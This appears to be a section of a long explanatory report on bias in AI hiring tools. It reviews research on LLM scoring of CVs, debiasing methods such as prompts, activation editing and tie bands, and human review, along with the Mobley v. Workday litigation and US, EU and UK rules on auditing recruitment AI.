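The same Japanese experiment also told the models to disregard the candidate's name and gender and judge only skills, experience and achievements. This was much less effective than removing the name. Women's advantage, measured in standard deviations of the difference between paired scores, fell from 0.38 to 0.29 for GPT-4o and from 0.15 to 0.08 for DeepSeek-V3, but rose from 0.07 to 0.13 for Llama 3.3 70B.

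Some fairness instructions seem to make bias worse. In *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo (2026) had seven models, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, act as hiring managers. The models assessed 120 real CVs from 24 fields under different names or pronouns. They rated the candidate's qualifications, decided whether to hire, and proposed a salary, each in a separate request.

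Overall, women were 14% more likely to be hired than men with the same CV, but most models offered them less money. The largest pay gap was in consulting, where Mistral offered women 89 cents for every dollar it offered men. Across all fields, the gap was under three cents per dollar.

The researchers then asked the models to explain their answers, to uphold "diversity, equity, and inclusion", or to do both. None of these instructions reliably reduced bias, and asking for explanations made the models 15–40% less likely to hire anyone.

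Their measure of bias is a poor way to compare prompts, however. For two groups it is

bias = 1 − p

where *p* is the p-value for the difference between them. With three groups, they average the results for the three pairs. But a p-value depends on the number of requests as well as the size of the gap. If a model is perfectly fair, its p-value is about equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so the measure averages about 0.5 instead of 0.

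The measure also hardly changes once a gap is clearly significant. When GPT-3.5 made hiring decisions about candidates with men's and women's names, the p-value was 0.012 with the original prompt and about 3 × 10⁻²¹ with the diversity statement. Because the number of requests was the same, the gap had probably grown a lot, yet the measured bias only rose from 0.99 to 1.00. An auditor should compare the gaps themselves, with confidence intervals. The models in this experiment date from 2023 and early 2024.

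### When realistic details bring the bias back

An instruction to avoid bias that works in a simple test can fail in use. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) gave models real IT CVs with names suggesting Black or white men or women. They tried four instructions, from a reminder of discrimination law to a detailed statement of fairness principles. With short, generic prompts, the gaps between groups were close to zero.

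Adding a company's name, its location and text about its culture from its careers page widened Mistral Small 24B's gap in interview rates from 2 to 11 percentage points in favour of Black candidates, even though the same instructions were still in place. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed gaps of 6 to 9 points in the same direction. Gender gaps were generally smaller and favoured women.

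The racial gap disappeared when the commercial models reasoned before answering, but it returned when the prompt told them to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Karvonen and Marks suspected that diversity language on Meta's careers page was causing the gaps, but the gaps were about as large after they deleted that language.

*Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) later tested seven models on the same collection of CVs, paired with job descriptions, and found gaps of about 3 to 5 points, again favouring women and Black candidates. *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (2026) used its own hiring task and found no significant differences in hiring rates between groups. The bias evidently depends on the setup, so an employer has to test a fairness instruction inside the full prompt it will use.

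### Editing the model's internal representation

Karvonen and Marks also tried to stop the models from using race and gender at all. While an LLM processes text, it represents each piece of a word as a long list of numbers, called an activation. The researchers averaged the activations for texts about white people and for texts about Black people, and used the difference to find a direction associated with race. They did the same for gender. They then moved every activation to the midpoint between the two groups along each direction:

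v′ = v − (v · u − b)u

Here *v* is the original activation, *u* is the direction, scaled to length 1, and *b* is the midpoint. Suppose an activation has only two numbers, and the first tracks race, averaging 4 for white names and 2 for Black names. The midpoint is 3, so the edit changes both (5, 2) and (1, 2) to (3, 2). The second number, which might represent experience, stays the same.

This brought the gaps below 2.5 percentage points in every test and usually below 1. It also worked when the only signal of race was a historically Black college such as Howard or Morehouse. Karvonen and Marks cite an earlier attempt by other researchers that only halved the bias and worked poorly when the prompt changed.

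To measure the cost, they tested the models on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects:

| Model in Karvonen and Marks | MMLU before | MMLU after |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 79.9% | 79.8% |
| Gemma-2 27B | 75.7% | 75.2% |
| Gemma-3 27B | 77.3% | 76.2% |
| Gemma-3 12B | 73.2% | 69.5% |

The loss in MMLU score is negligible for two models but substantial for the smallest. MMLU does not measure whether a model can still identify the better candidate. The average acceptance rate changed by at most 1.8 points in settings without bias, but a model could accept as many candidates as before and still choose worse ones.

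The edit requires access to the model's internals, so employers that use GPT or Claude through an online service cannot apply it. Its tests covered only Black and white candidates and two genders, and the prompts usually lacked a detailed job description. *Biases in the Blind Spot* replicated the bias but did not test the edit, and no one seems to have independently replicated the edit's results in hiring. The method is promising for employers that run open-weight models, provided they test it on the job applications they receive.

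### Ties and cut-offs

An employer that cannot change the model can still change how it uses the scores. Suppose a model's scores for the same CV vary between runs with a standard deviation of 2 points out of 100. The difference between two equally good candidates' scores has a standard deviation of about 2.8 points and exceeds 5.5 points only 5% of the time. The employer could treat candidates within 5.5 points of each other as tied and choose between them at random.

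If the model also takes one point off for Armenian names, a German-named candidate beats an equally good Armenian-named one 64% of the time under strict ranking. Treating close scores as ties lowers this to 52%, but a candidate who really is three points better than a rival then wins 59% of the time instead of 86%. Breaking ties with a second job-related measure, such as a work sample, would recover some of that loss.

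Averaging ten runs reduces the random variation but leaves the one-point bias in place. The German-named candidate would then win 87% of the time, because the bias would decide more of the comparisons.

Lowering the cut-off for everyone also helps, because when more people pass, a small bias excludes a smaller share of a group. But the employer has to pay for more interviews, and the bias remains in the scores.

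### Adding a human reviewer

A reviewer can correct a biased recommendation only by being willing to depart from it. Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, tested this with 528 people in the United States, who completed 1,526 usable selection tasks for 16 occupations. Each task had two white and two non-white candidates with equally good CVs, plus an unqualified fifth candidate. Participants had four minutes to choose three people, so anyone who avoided the unqualified candidate had to favour one side. The table shows how often they chose both white candidates:

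| Simulated AI recommendations | High-status jobs | Low-status jobs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49% | 41% |
| One white and one non-white candidate | 49% | 54% |
| Mostly white candidates | 75% | 70% |
| Only white candidates | 90% | 85% |
| Mostly non-white candidates | 25% | 23% |
| Only non-white candidates | 9% | 14% |

Participants largely followed the recommendations whichever way they were biased, and even those who rated them as poor were sometimes swayed. When participants took a test of unconscious associations between race and status before choosing, they selected candidates who did not fit the stereotype up to 13% more often, but none of the individual comparisons behind this figure was statistically significant.

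The candidates were equally good, so the experiment shows that people follow a biased recommendation when choosing between equal candidates, but not that they would accept a clearly worse one. Most participants also had little or no hiring experience.

Professional recruiters in Denmark did better. Kaya and Bogers's *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026) analysed 58,765 vacancies at Jobindex, a job portal where Kaya works. The impact ratio for women was 0.81 when recruiters ignored the AI's recommendations and 0.85 when they consulted them. If Jobindex had simply contacted the AI's top candidates, the ratio would have been 0.70.

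Recruiters decided when to consult the AI, so the difference between 0.81 and 0.85 may come from the kinds of vacancy involved. The ratios also compare contacted candidates with everyone in the database, so a month with many vacancies for bricklayers would lower them even if there were no bias. A better comparison uses only the vacancies where recruiters consulted the list, so the mix of vacancies cannot explain the result. In those vacancies, the ratio improved from 0.71 for the AI's top candidates to 0.79 for the people recruiters chose from the list.

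These recruiters could also search the database themselves, which many reviewers cannot do. A reviewer should assess some candidates before seeing their scores and review a sample of those the system rejected. Reading the model's reasons is not enough to detect bias. Karvonen and Marks examined 63 CVs for which Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision when the name changed, and its reasoning never mentioned race or gender.

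### Why adjusting scores by group can be unlawful

Adding a point to every woman's score may be illegal in the United States, even if the model took a point off each one and adding it back seems the most precise repair. The Civil Rights Act of 1991 forbids employers to adjust the scores of employment-related tests, or use different cut-offs, on the basis of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. Some of the corrections that researchers tried on the AMAS data would be risky for the same reason, because they changed decisions according to sex.

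Congress was reacting to a practice called race norming. In the 1980s, the federal employment service reported applicants' results on an aptitude test as percentiles within their own racial group, so two people with the same answers could get different results. The Act does not define "employment related tests", and no court seems to have decided whether an LLM's rating of a CV is one. An employer would be unwise to assume that it isn't.

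Treating near-equal scores as ties is safer because the same rule applies to everyone. In 2001, a US federal appeals court accepted this practice for promotions in Chicago's fire department, but warned that it would be forbidden if its purpose was to raise one race's scores. Using race or sex to break the ties is a separate risk. Where women are under-represented, EU law lets an employer prefer a woman to an equally qualified man if the employer still considers each candidate individually. It does not allow an automatic preference for a less qualified candidate.

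The case for outcome-based correction is strongest when the score is wrong. If women who score 59 do the job as well as men who score 60, a cut-off of 60 for everyone rejects women who are as good as men who pass. An employer may also know that a model is biased but be unable to find the cause among its billions of weights, and candidates lose interviews while the employer searches.

Opponents reply that error may cause only part of a gap in selection rates, so a correction that makes the rates equal may go too far. The correction also leaves the faulty factor in the system, so an employer can select men and women at equal rates and still reject women it should have selected.

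It is better to use outcomes to find the problem and choose among neutral remedies. In the New Haven firefighters' case, the Supreme Court accepted that, before giving a test, an employer may consider how to design it so that everyone has a fair opportunity. Replacing a biased model before it scores anyone is therefore much safer legally than changing candidates' results afterwards, though choosing a model purely for its racial outcomes could still lead to a lawsuit.

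### The retest

Correcting a score for one group can harm another. Paraschou, Clemmensen and Das (2026), in *Intra-Fairness Dynamics*, trained three small models to avoid gender bias, then tested them on benchmark questions about nine personal attributes, some of them protected. Average results improved for most attributes, but when a question gave too little information to answer, all three models became more likely to choose a person based on physical appearance instead of answering "unknown". The study did not test hiring decisions.

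In *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring*, Wang, Shen and Thaler (2026) compared ten models before and after post-training. The advantages of women and Black candidates grew about fivefold, while the penalty for disabled candidates more than doubled. An auditor who checked only race and gender would have missed that penalty.

Suppose Nadia's employer replaces the German-degree bonus with a bonus for a payroll-law course taken in the past three years. For the retest, it also gives every applicant a short work sample:

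| Measure | Old formula, last year's applicants | New formula, last year's applicants | New formula, this year's applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impact ratio, raised abroad | 0.60 | 0.95 | 0.82 |
| Impact ratio, women | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Impact ratio, aged 40 or over | 0.98 | 0.74 | 0.72 |
| Passing applicants who do well on the work sample | 70% | 78% | 77% |

Rerunning last year's applications shows that the new formula caused the improvement, because the applicants are the same. But the employer may have tried several formulas and kept the one that happened to suit those applicants best, so this year's 0.82 is a better estimate than 0.95. The new formula also selects more capable people, but it disadvantages older applicants, many of whom took the course long ago. The employer should try dropping the three-year limit, then repeat the whole retest with applicants it has not yet used.

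## Who must audit and who is liable

Few laws would require Nadia's employer to run that retest. New York City's Local Law 144 is unusual in requiring an independent audit. Elsewhere in the United States, the main reason to look for bias is the risk of a lawsuit. That risk depends on whom a rejected candidate can sue and what evidence the candidate can get. The parties in *Mobley v. Workday*, a case in California, are litigating both questions.

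### A hundred rejections

In February 2023, Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, sued Workday instead of the employers that had rejected him. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024) sets out his allegations. Since 2017, he had applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that use Workday's recruiting software and been rejected every time. One rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied. His CV gave 1995 as his graduation year and named Morehouse, a historically Black men's college, so the software could have inferred his age and race.

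A hundred rejections are weaker evidence of bias than they seem. BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026) reports that applicants sent more than 356 million applications through Workday's software in 2024 and employers made more than 27 million offers, about one for every 13 applications. If every application had that chance of success, someone who sent 100 would get no offer about once in 2,700 cases. If the chance were 3%, it would happen about once in 20. With so many applicants, some will be rejected 100 times through bad luck, and they are the most likely to sue. But at this stage Judge Rita Lin had to assume that Mobley's factual allegations were true and decide only whether they made a plausible case.

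### The vendor as the employer's agent

Workday argued that the federal discrimination laws did not apply to it because it was a software vendor. But those laws define "employer" to include an employer's agents, and Judge Lin held that a vendor can be an agent if employers delegate a traditional function to it, such as rejecting applicants. She cited an earlier case in which an appeals court held an outside benefits administrator liable for using mortality tables that gave men higher pensions.

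The ruling does not cover every software company. If an employer sorts applicants by birth date in a spreadsheet and rejects everyone over 40, the maker of the spreadsheet program is not the employer's agent, because the program takes no part in the decision. Workday's software, by contrast, allegedly recommends some candidates and rejects others.

Lin also tested Workday's position with a hypothetical in which a vendor secretly designs a tool to screen out graduates of historically Black colleges, and employers buy it without knowing this. The employers would have no discriminatory intent, so if the vendor were not liable either, nobody would be liable for intentional discrimination.

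The agent theory lets applicants sue the vendor as well as the employer. *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice* (Sellers, 2026) reports lawyers' advice that employers remain responsible for the tools they buy. Nadia's employer could not defend a biased score by saying that another company calculated it.

### What is still in dispute

The plaintiffs have since added claims and lost others. This is how the main ones stood in early December 2026:

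| Claim against Workday | Status |
|---|---|
| Disparate impact by race, sex, age and disability under federal law | Undecided |
| Discrimination by race, sex and age under California law | Undecided; allowed to proceed in June 2026 |
| Intentional discrimination by race and age | Dismissed in 2024, but can return if evidence of intent emerges |
| Liability as an employment agency | Dismissed in 2024, because Workday allegedly screens candidates but does not find them |
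| Disparate impact on Asian American applicants | Dismissed in June 2026 on procedural grounds |
| Liability for using the tools in Workday's own hiring | Struck out in June 2026 on procedural grounds |

No court has found that Workday's software put anyone at a disadvantage. The company calls the claims against it false. In a statement quoted in Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026), it said its tools make no hiring decisions and consider only qualifications.

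The June 2026 ruling allows California law to cover applicants who live outside the state. Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion* that Workday allegedly designed and ran the tools from its California headquarters. Under California law, a vendor can also be directly liable for what it does on an employer's behalf, even if the employer is not liable.

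Lin also let one plaintiff pursue a claim about proxies for disability. According to HR Dive, this plaintiff has asthma and has survived cancer, and alleges that the software screens out people whose records suggest medical leave or recovery from illness. An auditor could test this by adding a year's break to a CV while keeping the total experience the same.

The age claim has a legal weakness that an audit cannot fix. HR Dive reported that Lin ruled earlier in 2026 that the federal age law protects job applicants as well as employees, but two federal appeals courts in other regions have rejected disparate-impact claims by applicants. Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* records that in July she refused to let Workday appeal immediately. If Workday loses and a higher court later disagrees with her about applicants, the federal age claim could fail even if the plaintiffs have proved a disparity.

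### The age collective

In a collective action, people with similar claims join one lawsuit by opting in. In its *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025), the US District Court for the Northern District of California opened the age claim to people aged 40 or over who had applied through Workday since September 2020 and been "denied employment recommendations". A person qualifies only if their application went through Workday's AI, the AI did not recommend them, and the result reached the employer or caused an automatic rejection.

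This certification was provisional and required only plausible allegations. It only let the court notify people who might want to join. Workday objected that employers had rejected 1.1 billion applications through its software in the period, so hundreds of millions of people might receive a notice. People often cite that figure as a measure of the case, but it includes rejections in which the AI features played no part.

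The court left the parties to decide what counts as a recommendation, and their definition can change the result of an audit. One of the disputed features, Candidate Skills Match, compares a CV with a job advertisement and labels the match "strong", "good", "fair" or "low". Suppose it scores 1,000 applicants under 40 and 1,000 older ones. It labels 300 of the younger applicants "strong" and 300 "good", compared with 200 and 360 of the older ones. The impact ratio for older applicants is 0.67 if only "strong" counts as a recommendation, and 0.93 if "good" counts too.

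More than 15,000 people have joined. In September 2026 the plaintiffs also asked for a class action covering race, sex, age and disability, which could include millions of people who have not opted in. On 10 November Workday opposed that request and asked Lin to break up the age collective. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises its arguments:

- There is no evidence that the AI scored most of the people who joined.
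- The three disputed features came from two different companies, which trained them on different data, and each customer chooses whether and how to use them.
- The plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age, because the data they obtained did not include it, and gave no opinion on causation.
- Applicants reported the same outcomes from 112 employers that had turned on a disputed feature as from nearly 500 that had not.

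The last argument is weak because people who join a lawsuit about rejections will mostly report rejections, whether or not the software caused them. A better test would compare the success rates of all older and younger applicants at the same employers before and after each employer turned the feature on.

The second argument is stronger, because pooling different tools and employers can hide a disparity or create a false one, as in the warehouse and office example. Lin accepted in 2025 that the effect might vary between employers, but held that the plaintiffs could still try to prove an overall disparity. She can examine the evidence more strictly at the hearing on 9 March 2027. If she breaks up the collective, its members would have to sue individually. Few are likely to do so, because the statistical evidence would probably cost more than one person could win.

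### What evidence the plaintiffs can get

The evidence is missing partly because access to it is limited. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California, Workday can see which customers have turned on AI features and, with a customer's consent, what score an applicant received. Employers might not record applicants' ages, but graduation years would often give a usable estimate.

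In May 2026, however, another judge in the case refused to make Workday hand over its customers' applicant data. Maatman, Brown and Underwood report in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing And Applicant Data* that the judge did not consider the data under Workday's control, even though Workday's contracts let it release the data under a court order. Some employers that received demands for the same data had told the plaintiffs to get them from Workday.

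The judge also allowed Workday to withhold data from its own bias tests. Attorney-client privilege protected the data because Workday's lawyers had selected it and used the test results to give legal advice. But Workday had to produce reports on the make-up of its own workforce, because it uses the same tools to hire. These reports might be evidence of what the company knew about disparities, but not of how the tools scored applicants to other employers.

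Workday can therefore tell the public that it rigorously tests its products while withholding the test data from the people suing it. Privilege has a good purpose, since a company might not test at all if it feared the results would become evidence against it. But unpublished tests give candidates no reason to trust the tool. An outside expert could instead run a copy of the software on pairs of applications that differ only in graduation year, without using any real applicant's data.

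Another lawsuit seeks to give candidates more information directly. *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026) describes *Kistler v. Eightfold AI*, a suit filed in January 2026 that alleges Eightfold compiled profiles and scores of applicants without adequate disclosure. The suit relies on consumer-reporting law, which lets people see and dispute their credit reports. If that law applies, candidates could find errors in their profiles without first proving discrimination.

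### Federal policy and state law

The federal government now gives plaintiffs less help. In April 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, telling agencies to make disparate-impact enforcement a low priority. The EEOC had supported Mobley in court in 2024 but decided in September 2025 to close complaints based only on disparate impact. The order does not affect direct discrimination, such as iTutorGroup's age limits.

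Congress wrote disparate impact into Title VII in 1991, and a president cannot repeal a statute. Candidates must still complain to the EEOC first, but they can sue once it closes their case. They do lose an investigator who can demand an employer's records, which would be especially useful when the employer and the vendor each refer plaintiffs to the other.

States can also enforce their own laws, although the order told the attorney general to consider whether federal law overrides state rules on disparate impact. Three states have put the following rules into force:

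| State | Main rules | In force since |
|---|---|---|
| California | Discrimination law expressly covers automated systems; employers must keep records for four years; courts can consider bias testing | October 2025 |
| Illinois | Employers may not use AI that has a discriminatory effect, or use postcodes as a proxy, and must tell people when they use AI | January 2026 |
| Connecticut | Using AI is no defence to a discrimination claim; the state's human rights commission can consider bias testing | October 2026 |

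In October 2027, Connecticut will add fuller duties to inform candidates. In Colorado, a 2024 act would have required developers and employers to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination, but legislators delayed it and then replaced it in May 2026. Mills presents reasonable care as the current standard without separating the two acts, so an employer should check the new act before relying on that standard.

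None of the three laws in the table requires an independent audit, but California and Connecticut give employers a reason to test. An employer that wants credit for its tests will normally have to disclose them, which gives up the secrecy that protected Workday's tests. The employer may be tempted to test privately first and publish only a favourable result, so a court or regulator should ask how many tests it ran.

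### The EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 works more like product-safety law, with duties that apply before anyone complains. It classes AI for recruitment as high-risk, including software that targets job advertisements, filters applications or evaluates candidates. The Act's stated reason is that such systems can affect people's careers and livelihoods and perpetuate old patterns of discrimination.

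Nadia's points formula is probably outside the Act, whose definition of AI excludes systems that only follow rules written by people. The Act covers the LLM that rated her from 1 to 10. Anti-discrimination law applies to both.

The Act divides the duties between the provider, which develops the system, and the deployer, which uses it. A provider must manage risks, examine its data for bias, document the system, design it for human oversight and register it in an EU database. A deployer must follow the instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor it, and keep its logs for at least six months. It must also tell candidates that it is using the system. Deployers that are public bodies must also assess the system's effect on fundamental rights before first using it.

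An employer can become a provider without writing any software. If Nadia's employer uses a general-purpose chatbot to score applicants, it may have turned a system that was not high-risk into a high-risk one, and so taken on the provider's duties.

Even then, providers of recruitment tools check their own compliance, and the Act does not require an outside audit. But public bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality bodies, can demand the documentation and, if it is insufficient, ask for a test of the system. These powers could give them evidence that the plaintiffs in *Mobley* have struggled to obtain.

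These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them until 2 December 2027 at the latest. The European Parliament and the member states favoured making that a fixed date, so employers can plan for December 2027 but should confirm the date in the amended Act.

Data protection law also restricts how auditors in Europe use personal data. The GDPR gives special protection to data on ethnic origin, health and religion, but not to data on sex, age or nationality, which an auditor can use under the ordinary rules. The AI Act lets providers of high-risk systems use specially protected data to detect and correct bias if no other data, including synthetic data, would work. They must restrict access to the data, keep it from other parties and delete it once they have corrected the bias. Auditors can avoid most of these restrictions by running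 a paired test with invented CVs, but not if they compare selection rates by ethnicity.

If a candidate who sues under EU discrimination law establishes facts that suggest discrimination, the employer has to disprove it. In 2012 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a rejected applicant had no right to learn whether the employer had hired someone else, but that a court could count a complete refusal to disclose information against the employer.

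### British guidance

Britain has no equivalent of the AI Act, and no general law there requires bias audits of hiring tools. The Equality Act covers discriminatory scores, and the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) enforces data protection law. In 2024 the ICO reported on voluntary audits of companies that supply AI recruitment tools. Some tools let recruiters filter out candidates with certain protected characteristics. Others guessed gender and ethnicity from names, and the ICO considered these guesses too inaccurate for monitoring bias.

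The ICO made almost 300 recommendations to the suppliers. It advises employers to assess the risks to candidates before buying a tool, ask the supplier how it has tested for bias, and agree in the contract who is responsible for what. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 relaxed the restrictions on fully automated decisions, but an employer that makes one must still tell the candidate and offer a way to contest it and have a human intervene. Whether a decision counts as automated can depend on how people use the score, as the AMAS litigation showed.

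### Who should do the audit

| Auditor | Best access | Main blind spot | Incentive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor | The software, its settings and its scores | Whom its customers hired | Sell the product and avoid creating evidence against it |
| Paid auditor | Data supplied by the client | Data the client leaves out | Keep the client |
| Regulator | Records it can demand by law | Problems that nobody reports | Follow political priorities within a budget |
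| Outside researchers | Public models and their own test applications | Private prompts, settings and applicants | Publish striking results |

Vendors know the most about how their software works, but their contracts may keep them from seeing how it affects people. Eightfold had both scores and outcomes, but nobody outside the company could supply the error rates missing from its study.

Paid auditors can be more independent, but under Local Law 144 the companies choose and pay them. The New York comptroller's review also suggested that their audits need checking. Sellers mentions Stanford research that found a tool can pass an audit of its overall results and still systematically screen out some groups. Even an honest auditor can therefore miss a problem if the law requires the wrong measure.

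Outside researchers, who have no client to please, produced most of the evidence on LLMs in the previous sections. Nearly all of it concerns general-purpose models, because vendors rarely let outsiders test a finished product. Researchers also have their own reasons to prefer a dramatic figure, as the 85% result for white names showed.

Changing who pays the auditor can help. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran an experiment with pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat. Some factories chose and paid their auditor as usual. Others were randomly assigned an auditor, who received a fixed fee from a central fund and was subject to spot checks. The assigned auditors gave far fewer false passes. A city could do the same for hiring tools by charging every employer that uses one a fee, assigning the auditors and having researchers repeat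 a sample of the tests.
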